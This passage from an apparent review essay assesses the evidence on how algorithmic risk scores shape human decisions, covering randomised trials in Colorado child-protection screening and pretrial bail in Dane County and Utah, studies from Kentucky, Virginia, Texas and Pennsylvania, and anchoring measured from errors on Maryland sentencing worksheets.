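*Better Together?* deals with most of these problems by assigning families at random. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. The latest version of the paper, dated February 2026, analyses 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Every weekday morning, three or four teams of about five people met to discuss the reports received since the last meeting.

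Each discussion began with someone reading the allegation aloud. A team member, usually the supervisor, then entered the report's number into the tool. For families in the intervention group, the screen listed every child's score and showed the highest most prominently. A chart in the corner showed what share of children with a given score were removed from home within two years, which was less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for 15, and 48 percent for 20. For control families the screen showed no score, and the note-taker typically wrote "No Score". The team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision.

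Teams recorded 73 percent of the available scores. They recorded low and high scores at about the same rate, so they do not seem to have written down only the scores they found striking.

For 11 percent of the children in the trial's intervention group, the team tried to open the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. These children's later hospital records resembled those of the control group, as would be expected if seeing the score affected outcomes and being in the intervention group alone did not. There were only about 250 of these children, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

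Teams screened in about 30 percent of children whether or not they had the score. In the control group, the screen-in rate was nearly the same at every score level, and access to the tool hardly changed that.

Access instead changed which children teams investigated at a given score. When a team closed a report, the agency did not investigate the child at that point, so the child's later hospital visits give some indication of how much danger the team had overlooked. Grimon and Mills built a harm index from six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, urgent admissions and drug-related visits. Among children whose reports were closed, the index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

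Other tests support the same conclusion. Investigators found injuries on 6 percent of screened-in children when the team could not see the score, and on about 11 percent when it could. The investigators did not normally see the score themselves, so the increase probably reflects a change in which children they visited. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those with *fewer* worrying hospital visits in the previous six months. That tendency disappeared when teams could see the score, even though they could not see medical records in either case.

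Some children had a score of 20, but teams decided not to investigate them. These children later had harm scores almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only about 0.1 above average when teams could see the score. Teams closed reports on top-scoring children at about the same rate in both groups, but seeing the score seems to have made them better at choosing which ones to close (p = 0.07).

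### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Children in the intervention group had about 0.132 hospital admissions involving an injury each, compared with 0.166 in the control group, a reduction of 21 percent (p ≈ 0.07). Access to the tool reduced the overall harm index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Both results measure the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not teams used it. Adjusting the index result for the share of teams that recorded a score gives an estimated reduction of about 0.07 standard deviations from using the tool. This estimate does not rely on comparing teams that looked at the score with teams that did not.

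Access also cut the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm distribution, from 1.5 percent in the control group to 0.6 percent in the intervention group. This is the most precise of the health results, but Grimon and Mills did not pre-register that analysis. They pre-specified the six components of the harm index, but not the index itself. All six components fell, though none significantly at the 5 percent level. A simple count of distinct visits in the same categories gives a weaker result (p = 0.10).

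The result also depends on investigations preventing a good deal of harm. Randomisation gave the two groups roughly the same average danger at the start. If the children whose reports teams closed were 0.06 standard deviations safer when the score was available, the children they investigated, a group less than half as large, must have been in more danger by about 0.14 standard deviations. For average harm to fall by 0.05 across the whole group, investigations had to prevent more than that extra 0.14. This is possible, but it would be a large effect. For comparison, children removed to foster care during the trial had harm scores 0.46 standard deviations above the rest.

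The agency's own records do not clearly confirm the improvement, since the trial found no significant change in removals from home or in later hotline calls. The trial had little power to detect a change in removals, and hotline calls depend on who is watching a family as well as on what happens to the child. Still, the evidence that the tool protected children rests mainly on one set of hospital outcomes, with most p-values just above or below the usual significance threshold.

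In the trial's control arm, where teams could not see the score, they screened in Black children with below-median scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with below-median scores. When teams could see the score, the two rates were similar. Seeing a low score may have led teams to reconsider a suspicion that the family's record did not support. But the size of this change is very uncertain, because the sample included only 170 Black children and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

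### Why screening did not follow the score

Grimon and Mills give several reasons why high-scoring children need not receive more investigations, even if the tool predicted danger and teams read its scores. The current allegation is often enough to decide whether to investigate, and the score does not take it into account. Before the trial, the county trained staff with examples of this. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history and a high score should not be investigated if the new call describes nothing that the law counts as maltreatment.

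Many high-scoring children were already known to the agency. Of those who scored 20, the highest score, 30 percent had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. Another visit might add little, even if the child remained at high risk, so a team that wants to investigate where it would do the most good will sometimes choose a child with a lower score.

This explains why screening did not follow the score, but not how seeing the score improved the teams' choices. The discussion notes provide some evidence that teams with the score could concentrate on what it left out. The share of discussions with words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", was 4.3 percentage points higher when the score was available (p = 0.039), and the share with references to siblings or custody was 4.1 points higher (p = 0.059). The reduction in harm was also concentrated among complicated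 cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes.

But word counts are weak evidence of a change in reasoning. The researchers trained a model to predict, from the topics in a team's notes, whether the team had access to the score. Its area under the curve was about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They also cannot rule out that any number would have helped by reminding teams to think about family history. A trial could test this by showing some teams a plain summary of the history with no score. If those teams improved as much as teams shown the score, the improvement would not be due to the prediction itself.

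### What changed from the earlier drafts

An earlier draft of *Better Together?* reported that workers with access to the tool appeared to shift investigations slightly away from high-scoring children and towards low-scoring ones (p = 0.098). The latest version withdraws this finding, which the researchers traced to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow meeting. According to the discussion notes, teams at that meeting did not consult the tool. Excluding those children, access makes little difference to the relationship between scores and investigations.

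Dropping cases after randomisation can introduce bias, especially if researchers drop the ones where nobody used the treatment. Here they dropped the overflow meetings from both arms of the trial, which is reasonable if a family's chance of going to one did not depend on its arm. But nobody consulted the score in those 544 decisions, so it could not have influenced them, and including them was still enough to produce an apparent effect with a p-value below 0.10. This is a reason to be a little more cautious about the trial's other marginal results, such as the reduction in injuries, which has a p-value of 0.068.

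The new version also corrects a claim about inequality. Earlier drafts reported a statistically significant reduction (p < 0.01) in health gaps across race, ethnicity, sex and income taken together. That result came from a statistical command that could not handle variables sharing a name. The estimated reductions are still large, at 50 to 80 percent, but they are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

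### What teams said about the numbers

Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The transcripts come closer than screening rates or notes to showing how teams reacted when they saw a score. They come from the trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which made the score available to some teams and not others. Teams with access opened the score only after they had discussed the report and reached a view.

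Mid-range scores frustrated caseworkers. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, opened the score, and found an 8, which left them as unsure as before. Another caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." A third called such scores "useless". This is a weakness in the tool, because undecided teams have the most to gain from advice.

The caseworkers' reading of the middle scores was also questionable. The display showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, but the teams discussed only the score. In Douglas County, fewer than 5 percent of children scoring below 9 were later removed, compared with 35 percent of those scoring 20. A score of 8 therefore indicates a risk near the bottom of the range, even though it is near the middle of the scale. Eiermann and colleagues found no team that decided what removal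 rate was high enough to investigate and compared each report with it.

Teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores but did not necessarily follow them. When an extreme score matched their view, they said it made sense and moved on. The researchers found no case of anyone criticising a score that agreed with the team. When a score conflicted with their view, teams usually looked for a fault in it. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In another case with a score of 19, a caseworker argued that the tool had missed that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually come home from school.

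Some of these criticisms were sound. The tool could not account for a parent having recently stopped taking medication, or a child now living with a different adult. But teams raised such points only when they disagreed with the score, and a score of 19 that they agreed with could have been wrong for the same reasons.

Teams changed their decision after seeing a score in only two cases, and in both a high score prompted more scrutiny. They had planned to close both reports. The first alleged physical abuse but lacked important details. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's lacerations, which nobody could rule out as signs of abuse, and urged the others to reconsider. The second alleged sexual abuse, and the team had planned to close it because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and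 proposed combining the two investigations.

Two changes in 207 reports is a rate of about 1 percent, but that understates the effect of using the scores because only some of the teams had access to them. The transcripts also don't include any influence that nobody mentioned aloud. A caseworker might have argued for an investigation because she expected a high score, and one team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to reverse its decision to close a report. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

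Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether scores were associated with decisions and found no significant association. They take this as confirmation that the scores rarely led teams to reconsider. But the test measures agreement between scores and decisions, not influence, and it is imprecise. Within the margin of error, a report scoring ten points higher could have anywhere from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher odds of investigation. The two recorded changes of mind are better evidence, because in those cases the team had stated its decision before it saw the score.

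The transcripts also give some evidence of whether teams can guess a hidden score. Staff sometimes guessed scores as a game, and they confidently expected high scores for families with long histories. They also speculated about scores for evening calls, which the software had not processed. But their guesses could differ widely (8 and 15 in one exchange), and some scores surprised the team that opened them. Teams like these would apply some, but not all, of the scoring pattern to cases where they couldn't see the score.

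### Three counties with similar tools

The three studies do not appear to share a county or any screening decisions. Grimon and Mills do not name the county in their Colorado trial, but it cannot be Douglas County, which they list as an earlier site for a similar tool. It is also unlikely to be the county with the morning and afternoon meetings. Teams there first saw scores in December 2021, 13 months after the Colorado trial began, and 17 percent of the children in that county's data were Black, compared with about 4 percent in the trial. The Douglas County transcripts overlap with the trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, so those two sources are not independent.

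All three tools use the same statistical method to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and none uses the current allegation. Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre helped build the two Colorado tools, and she co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings.

Even with similar tools, the effect of access on high-scoring cases varies between studies. Eiermann and colleagues report that access made teams in the Douglas County trial slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. The appendix to Haim and Vaithianathan also has positive estimates for the two highest score bands, but these have all the problems of the morning comparison. In the other Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found almost no change at any score. The timing of the display may explain part of the difference between the two trials, because Douglas County teams opened the score after forming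 a view, while teams in the other trial opened it before their main discussion. But the counties also differed in caseload and in how many reports they investigated, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of timing.

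## When judges and parole boards were given or denied a score

Courts number their cases, which makes a randomised trial fairly easy to run. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk gave each new criminal case the next number in sequence. If the last digit was even, court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. If the digit was odd, staff calculated the PSA but did not show it to the judge. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

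Imai and colleagues describe this as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. An earlier experiment, in Philadelphia in the 1980s, tested bail guidelines. The trial by Imai and colleagues assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Its interim results cover only the first case of each of the 1,891 people who entered in the first 12 months.

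The judge met each defendant at a short hearing soon after the arrest. The file always contained a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge could then accept a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond) or require cash bail. The judge's decisions in the two groups were as follows:

| Decision | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
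|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or less | 132 | 130 |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 106 | 113 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The share of defendants who received cash bail was 0.4 percentage points higher when the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the trial rules out a large effect on the overall rate but not one of 2 or 3 points.

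### The same total with different defendants

Total use of cash bail stayed stable because the two changes described earlier offset each other, with judges imposing it more often where the PSA favoured it and less often where it did not. The 8-point increase has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points and the 3-point decrease has one of roughly 4 points, so the decrease on its own could be chance. The evidence is stronger for the rise in agreement with the PSA, which combines the two changes.

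These estimates, weighted by the number of cases in each group, imply that seeing the PSA changed at least 5 of every 100 bail decisions. The number could be higher, because some changes within each group may also have cancelled each other out.

Seeing the PSA made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and these changes roughly balanced. Without the PSA, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation in 21 percent of cases and stricter in 9 percent. Seeing it removed about a seventh of the disagreements where the judge had been more lenient and nearly a quarter of those where the judge had been stricter. The judge was therefore more willing to become lenient than to become strict, but had fewer occasions to do so. The changes would not necessarily balance elsewhere, because each county draws up its own table of recommendations. With a more lenient table, the same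 judge might well have used cash bail less.

The PSA's effects on women and men may also have offset each other. The judge required cash bail from 21 percent of women without the PSA and 16 percent with it, while the rate for men rose from 26 to 28 percent. Imai and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, which seems right, since neither change is distinguishable from zero in the raw counts. They also found signs of harsher decisions for defendants aged 29 to 35. There is no obvious reason for this group to differ from adjacent age groups, and testing enough subgroups will usually produce a similar result by chance.

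### Were the changed decisions better?

Researchers cannot observe how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which makes it hard to judge the quality of the bail decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this selective labels problem arises because the data come from the decision system researchers want to improve.

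Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare two kinds of mistake across the groups despite this problem. A false negative is a signature bond for somebody who then misses court or commits a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for somebody who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can count the false positives in either group, but because cases were randomised, the researchers can work out the difference between the groups.

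In the paper by Imai and colleagues, 52.4 percent of defendants whose judge did not see the PSA received a signature bond and had no new crime on record afterwards. When the judge saw the PSA, the figure was 53.1 percent. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, the share who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both. The increase therefore implies that false positives, the defendants who received cash bail unnecessarily, fell by 0.7 points. It is impossible to tell which defendants benefited. False negatives also fell, from 22.4 to 21.3 percent of all cases.

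Together that makes 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, but the margin of error in this simple comparison is about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and likewise found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They conclude that the PSA did not improve the judge's decisions.

This is weaker evidence against the PSA than it may sound. If seeing the PSA changed 5 decisions in every 100, and each change corrected a mistake, the error rate would fall by 5 percentage points, but a comparison of the raw counts could still miss it. We can conclude from the trial with some confidence that the judge moved towards the recommendations, but it provides much less evidence about whether that was a good idea.

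The outcome data also differ between the two papers. Imai and colleagues report that 29 percent of defendants missed a court date, while Ben-Michael and colleagues report 18 percent. Yet both analyse the same number of cases with the same bail decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their data as only slightly updated. Until the researchers explain the gap, the findings on accuracy deserve more caution than the findings on decisions.

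Still, there are reasons to doubt that following this tool's recommendations more often would help much. Imai and colleagues estimated that cash bail was the best choice only slightly more often when the tool recommended it than when it recommended a signature bond, under various assumptions about how much weight to give to preventing crime and avoiding unnecessary harshness. Following every recommendation would also have meant cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, compared with 25 percent under the judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it would have produced substantially more false positives.

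Which system someone prefers depends on how bad they think each mistake is. For new violent crimes, the judge alone does better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. For missed court dates, the ratio has to be at least 1.63. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favoured the PSA alone.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the PSA would be worthwhile. With new crimes as the outcome, their policy would show it only when both six-point scores were relatively high and the violence flag was on. Even this policy would lower the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

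### Did harsher decisions reach the right people?

Cash bail is best reserved for people whose behaviour it would change, so Imai and colleagues tried to sort defendants by how they would respond to each decision. "Safe" defendants would not miss a court date or commit a new crime even on a signature bond. "Risky" defendants would do so whatever the judge decided. "Preventable" cases would do so on a signature bond but not under a large enough cash bail. For missed court dates, they estimate that 67 percent of defendants were safe, 20 percent risky and 13 percent preventable.

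A useful PSA would lead to more cash bail in preventable cases and less in safe ones. Imai and colleagues found little change in either group when the outcome was a missed court date or a new crime. The possible leniency towards women appeared in all the categories, so the PSA may not have helped the judge distinguish between higher-risk and lower-risk women. For men, when the outcome was a new violent crime, the study found hints of harsher decisions in the preventable and risky categories and little change in the safe one. That is closer to what the designers of the PSA intended, but only 109 of the 1,891 defendants had a recorded new violent crime.

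The sorting also requires the strong assumption that the recorded data include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. The judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family, which the data omit. Imai and colleagues checked how much their results would change if such missing information created a modest correlation. The results were largely the same, though very uncertain for women.

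### Judges who decided from paper files

A second trial of the PSA, in Utah, avoided the problem of missing information because its judges held no hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges and a sworn statement from the arresting officer, usually a paragraph or two long. They could search for the defendant's criminal history. They also saw the PSA for a random half of defendants. For *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) obtained the material the judges had read, including the officers' statements, and analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties.

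The trial assigned each defendant, rather than each case, to have the PSA shown or withheld, so someone whose PSA was visible at the first arrest would have a visible PSA at any later one. It excluded people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read. Because there was no hearing, judges could not influence defendants' behaviour directly by telling them about the PSA.

Judges ordered release without cash bail for 18.3 percent of defendants when they could not see the PSA and for 23.6 percent when they could. Some of these defendants stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. The two rates differ by 5.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points if the cases are independent. Nearly all of the difference came from cases in which the PSA recommended release, where the release rate rose from 20 to 28 percent. In the remaining cases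 it went from 15 to 16 percent, which could easily be chance.

The PSA increased agreement by about the same amount in the Utah and Dane County trials, even though one trial found a clear average effect and the other found almost none.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, PSA withheld | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Released without cash bail, PSA shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched recommendation, PSA withheld | 69.9% | 42.3% |
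| Decision matched recommendation, PSA shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Judge stricter than recommendation, PSA withheld | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| Judge more lenient than recommendation, PSA withheld | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by 5.6 points in Dane County and 6.0 points in Utah. The average effects on release differ because of how the judges had been deciding cases beforehand. Utah's judges were stricter than the PSA in more than half of all cases and more lenient in only one in twenty, so almost any move towards the recommendations meant more releases. Dane County's judges were often stricter than the PSA and often more lenient.

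This is a good reason not to treat the average effect as a measure of how much judges rely on a score. From release rates alone, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the score influenced Utah's judges but not Dane County's judge. Utah's judges were not deferential either, since they declined to release defendants without cash bail 72 percent of the time after seeing a recommendation to release.

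### What a triage score adds

Whether more releases are good or bad depends on what happens afterward and how much weight people give to it. The rearrest rates in the Utah paper imply that about 16 percent of defendants were rearrested within two years when judges did not see the PSA, and about 17 percent when they did. The difference of roughly 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so there may have been no increase.

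If both estimates are accurate, showing judges the PSA in 100 cases led to about five fewer cash-bail orders and just under one extra rearrest. Someone who thinks a rearrest is three times as bad as a cash-bail order would then prefer that judges see the PSA, but someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would prefer that they not see it.

Imai, Shin and colleagues formalise this sort of comparison and argue that risk scores leave out a relevant factor, the effect of cash bail. A risk score estimates only what will happen if the judge releases the defendant. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of rearrest if released, and cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10 percent but not change the second's. They have the same risk score, but the case for requiring bail is much stronger for the first.

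The researchers propose a "triage score" that would estimate the outcome under each available decision. It distinguishes four kinds of defendant: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those whom bail would keep out of trouble, those who would get into trouble either way, and those for whom bail would make things worse. Someone in the last group might, for instance, lose a job while in jail and then turn to crime. People can then rate how bad each decision would be for each kind of defendant. They can also include regret, an added penalty for imposing bail on someone who did not need it or for releasing someone whom bail would have kept out of trouble.

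No court has used such a score, and the paper does not build one for Utah. It instead uses the trial data to compare decisions made with and without the PSA under many different sets of penalties. The higher the penalty assigned to cash bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA were preferable, as expected, because they were more lenient. Adding a little regret also favoured the PSA, but the advantage levelled off as regret grew, because regret increased the penalty both for unnecessary bail and for releasing people whom bail would have stopped. For some combinations of penalties, the data did not show that either system was better.

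The Utah trial clearly shows whether the PSA changed decisions, but whether it improved them depends on how many unnecessary cash-bail orders a county should accept to prevent one crime. Even perfect data on rearrests could not settle that question.

### Kentucky's law and its fading effect

Most jurisdictions have introduced scores without testing them in a trial. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 making pretrial risk assessment mandatory, and Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied what judges did afterwards. The Intercept (2020), citing her study, reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The increase was larger for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk.

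The effect on detention was smaller than the effect on bail. An opinion article in The Hill describes a small fall in the detention rate, which also faded. The two effects can differ because many defendants would have paid their bail anyway. If judges stop requiring bail from 13 more defendants in every 100, and 9 of those would have paid it, only 4 more people leave jail.

By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. Stevenson attributes this to judges "going back to their prior ways." Unlike the fading that Haim and Vaithianathan found in child-protection screening, this decline cannot be a sign that officials had learned the scoring pattern, because Kentucky's judges would then have kept making different decisions than they did before 2011.

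A gradual change in defendants or charges could also have reduced the release rate. The 13 points measure the effect of the whole law, not the effect of seeing a score. In later work on Kentucky, Albright separately studies the recommendations that came with the scores.

Results elsewhere were quite different. The article in The Hill credits risk assessment with contributing to a dramatic fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey, while in Lucas County, Ohio, the detention rate rose after the county adopted a tool. These before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much of the change the tools caused. The comparison between Dane County and Utah suggests that a tool could raise detention in one place and lower it in another even if judges in both places responded to it the same way.

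### Longer and shorter sentences in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for judges to use in felony sentencing, with the aim of reducing its prison population. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable reduction in incarceration rates from the score's adoption.

In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that the score affected individual sentences, lengthening them for defendants with higher scores and shortening them for those with lower scores. Such opposite changes can leave the total stable, and in Virginia they defeated the purpose of the policy. Officials wanted judges to use low scores as a reason for leniency, but judges also used high scores as a reason for severity. Stevenson (2021) notes that this happened despite explicit instructions that the tool was meant to lower prison populations.

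Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that imprisoning higher-risk people in place of lower-risk ones reduced crime. Part of their explanation is that judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that the judges had aims besides preventing reoffending. A judge might think, for example, that a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime, even though youth usually raises the predicted risk.

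A small benefit would also be hard to detect. Suppose a state sentences 5,000 people a year, and the score leads judges to imprison 100 people with a 40 percent chance of reoffending instead of 100 people with a 25 percent chance. This would prevent about 15 people from reoffending, or 0.3 percent of everyone sentenced. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide such a change.

Virginia's judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) found that use of the state's tool varied widely among judges, who were also divided in their attitudes to it. A statewide average therefore combines judges who took the score seriously with others who paid it little attention.

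### Texas bail and Pennsylvania parole

After a large Texas county introduced a score, the results stayed closer to what its supporters wanted. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) found that judges released more defendants without requiring money and that pretrial detention fell. The change seems to have come mostly from poor defendants, who are the most likely to stay in jail because they cannot pay. The study found no change in violent reoffending before trial, but some signs of an increase in non-violent reoffending.

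In Texas, both the overall release rate and the mix of people released changed. The results fit those from Utah. However, a county that wants fewer people in jail may also directly encourage its judges to release more people, so the study cannot show how much of the leniency came from the score.

Pennsylvania's parole board received some of its computer forecasts too late for the hearing, which made the situation closer to a randomized trial. Berk could compare hearings with and without a forecast in the same period, and he also knew the forecasts that the board had not received in time.

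Berk found that the forecasts apparently had no effect on the overall release rate but changed which inmates the board released. The forecasts distinguished between re-arrest for violent and non-violent crimes, and the board seems to have used that distinction. Berk also concludes, on balance, that the forecasts reduced later re-arrests. That conclusion needs further assumptions, because delays in preparing forecasts do not ensure that the inmates released with and without one were alike in every other respect.

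Berk's finding on release resembles the one from Dane County, but his finding on re-arrest is more favourable. The tools may explain some of the difference, since Pennsylvania's forecasts came from machine learning and the PSA adds up points for nine factors. The decisions also differ. A parole board chooses among people already in prison, many of whom it will eventually release, while a bail judge deals with people who have not yet been convicted.

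### Two explanations for a small average

A small average effect can mean that judges held to their own view or that changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A before-and-after change in a county's jail population, like the one in Lucas County, cannot distinguish between these explanations. Berk's study and Stevenson and Doleac's can, because they look separately at people with different predicted risks. Both found a change in who was affected that was not visible in the total. Dane County provides the strongest evidence of cancellation in the courtroom, because its cases were randomised and the PSA was on file for every one.

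But the Dane County data also largely support the first explanation. When the judge could see the recommendations, about four-fifths of the judge's disagreement with them remained, compared with about nine-tenths in Utah. Judges in both places mostly kept to their own view when it differed from the PSA's recommendation. In the minority of cases where they followed the recommendation instead, the changes happened to offset each other in Dane County but produced a net change in Utah.

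Splitting cases by recommendation will not reveal all the opposite effects that cancel out. If a score made a judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with the same recommendation, the split would not show it, and researchers would have to divide the cases again by sex. The groups soon become very small. Among non-white women in Dane County, the judge required cash bail from 17 of 81 (21 percent) without the PSA and 6 of 73 (8 percent) with it. That would be a striking effect if it held up, but most of it would disappear if a few decisions had gone the other way. The trial continued for another 18 months after these cases, so its full data should give a better idea of whether the difference is real.

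## What happens when the displayed number is wrong

The Utah judges released more defendants when they could see the PSA. They may have learned from it which defendants were likely to stay out of trouble, or they may have moved towards whatever score was displayed. Comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot distinguish between these explanations, because decisions would follow the score under either one.

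This kind of drift is called anchoring. It means that a person's final judgment moves closer to a number they have already seen than the information in that number justifies. Suppose a supervisor reads a family's file and estimates a 10 percent chance that a court will remove the child. The tool then displays a score that corresponds to a 30 percent chance. If the tool's track record justifies moving to 18 percent, and she moves to 18, she has used the score sensibly. If she moves to 26, the last 8 points are anchoring. If she knew that a fault had made the tool pick its score at random, she would have no reason to move, so any movement would be anchoring.

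In a real office, nobody knows that 18 percent is the right place to stop. Researchers therefore look for changes in the displayed number that carry no information about the case, such as a clerk's mistake in copying a defendant's score for a judge.

### Splitting the number into a correct part and an error

Researchers who know both the number on display and the number that should have been there can write the first as a sum:

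displayed number = correct number + error

They can then estimate how decisions vary with each part:

decision = a + b × correct number + c × error

Here a is a baseline, b is the change in the decision for each unit of the correct number, and c, the error pass-through, is the change in the decision for each unit of error.

Decisions can follow the correct number because the official looks at the display or because she reaches a similar view from the same facts. If d is the weight on the display and g is the weight on the official's own reading of the facts, then:

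decision = a + d × displayed number + g × correct number

Replacing the displayed number with its two parts gives:

decision = a + (d + g) × correct number + d × error

So b = d + g and c = d, which makes c/b the share of the association that comes from the display. The ratio is 1 for an official who copies the display without opening the file, and 0 for one who ignores the display but shares the formula's priorities, however closely her decisions match the correct number.

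For example, suppose that b is 12 days in prison per recommended month and c is 6. Two defendants with identical records should both have a recommendation of 40 months, but a clerk writes 50 on the second worksheet. The second defendant can expect about 60 extra days. Someone whose record called for 50 months could expect about 120 extra days, half of them due to the displayed number.

As with any study of wrong scores, this works only if the errors are unrelated to anything else that affects the decision.

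A positive c shows that people relied on the display, but not that they were irrational to do so. A driver may run out of petrol because she trusted a faulty fuel gauge, but her trust was reasonable if she could not see into the tank and the gauge had always been right before. Her c would still be as large as her b. To establish anchoring, researchers would also have to show that she relied on the gauge more than its reliability justified, for instance by continuing to trust it when she knew it was broken.

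### Copying mistakes on Maryland's sentencing worksheets

Judges in Maryland receive a recommended range of prison time, which is advice about the sentence rather than a prediction of risk. Usually a prosecutor or probation agent fills in a worksheet with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, adds up the points, and looks up the range in a grid. Judges don't have to follow the range, and almost half of sentences are below its minimum.

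Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, recalculated the recommendations on about 17,000 worksheets and found that 10 percent were wrong. Of the 1,714 mistakes, 1,588 came from copying the wrong figures out of the grid, 100 from copying the wrong seriousness score, and 26 from adding incorrectly. The correct recommendation, measured as the midpoint of the range, averaged 45 months. Recommendations that were too low were off by an average of 18 months and those that were too high by 27 months, but a few large mistakes raised these averages, and the typical error was about a year.

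They estimated separate effects for months mistakenly added to the recommendation and months mistakenly removed from it. The table shows how many days the sentence changed for each month of the recommendation, with the ratio c/b in brackets.

| Offence type | Each correct month | Each month wrongly added | Each month wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | +11.8 | +6.1 (51%) | −6.7 (57%) |
| Violent | +21.5 | +12.6 (59%) | −21.7 (101%) |
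| Property | +13.0 | +0.5 (4%) | −2.1 (16%) |

In drug cases, about half of the association between recommendations and sentences came from the worksheet itself. The other half arose because judges and the people who wrote the guidelines broadly agreed about which cases were serious.

For violent offences, mistakes in the defendant's favour changed sentences more than mistakes against the defendant. Errors that made the displayed number too low averaged about 22 months and took roughly 16 months off the sentence, or 21.7 days for each month of error. Errors that made it too high averaged about 19 months and added roughly 8. Bushway and colleagues suggest judges are reluctant to impose a sentence that looks too long and readier to accept one that looks short.

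That asymmetry may not be very robust. Among the violent cases that ended in a plea bargain, about two-thirds of the total, each added month raised the sentence by 14.2 days and each missing month lowered it by 13.9 days.

The researchers report that, averaged over all offence types, errors about 18 months too low cut sentences by nearly 8 months, while errors 27 months too high added only about 4. This contrast is also hard to interpret, because applying the table's estimates to the errors in each offence type gives an average effect of between 5 and 6 months in both directions.

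For property offences, the researchers found no effect of errors in either direction. The result for high errors is fairly precise and rules out a pass-through of more than about 3 days per month. The result for low errors has a margin of error of about 12 days either way, so judges could have followed those errors as closely as they followed correct recommendations without the researchers detecting it.

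### Were the mistakes really accidental?

Errors were less common for offences that a court saw often, which suggests that the people who completed worksheets improved with practice. Bushway and colleagues otherwise found few signs of a pattern. In a joint test, wrong and correct worksheets did not differ significantly in the defendant's race, legal representation and other features (p = 0.22).

Plea bargaining is a more serious concern. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer might agree on a sentence and then enter a recommendation to match it. The apparent error would then reflect their deal, and the judge would be following the deal instead of the worksheet. In drug cases, 80 percent of defendants whose recommendations were too high had pleaded guilty under a bargain, compared with 74 percent of those with correct recommendations.

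The researchers tested this possibility by randomly labelling 1,752 correct worksheets as wrong and altering the figures so that part of each genuine recommendation was treated as a mistake. In drug cases, sentences rose by 13.9 days for each month of this invented excess, about as much as for other months. Real errors had only half the effect of correct months, so they were not simply genuine recommendations mislabelled as errors. But some could still have resulted from a deal, in which case the true pass-through in drug cases is below 6 days.

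### Why property cases might differ

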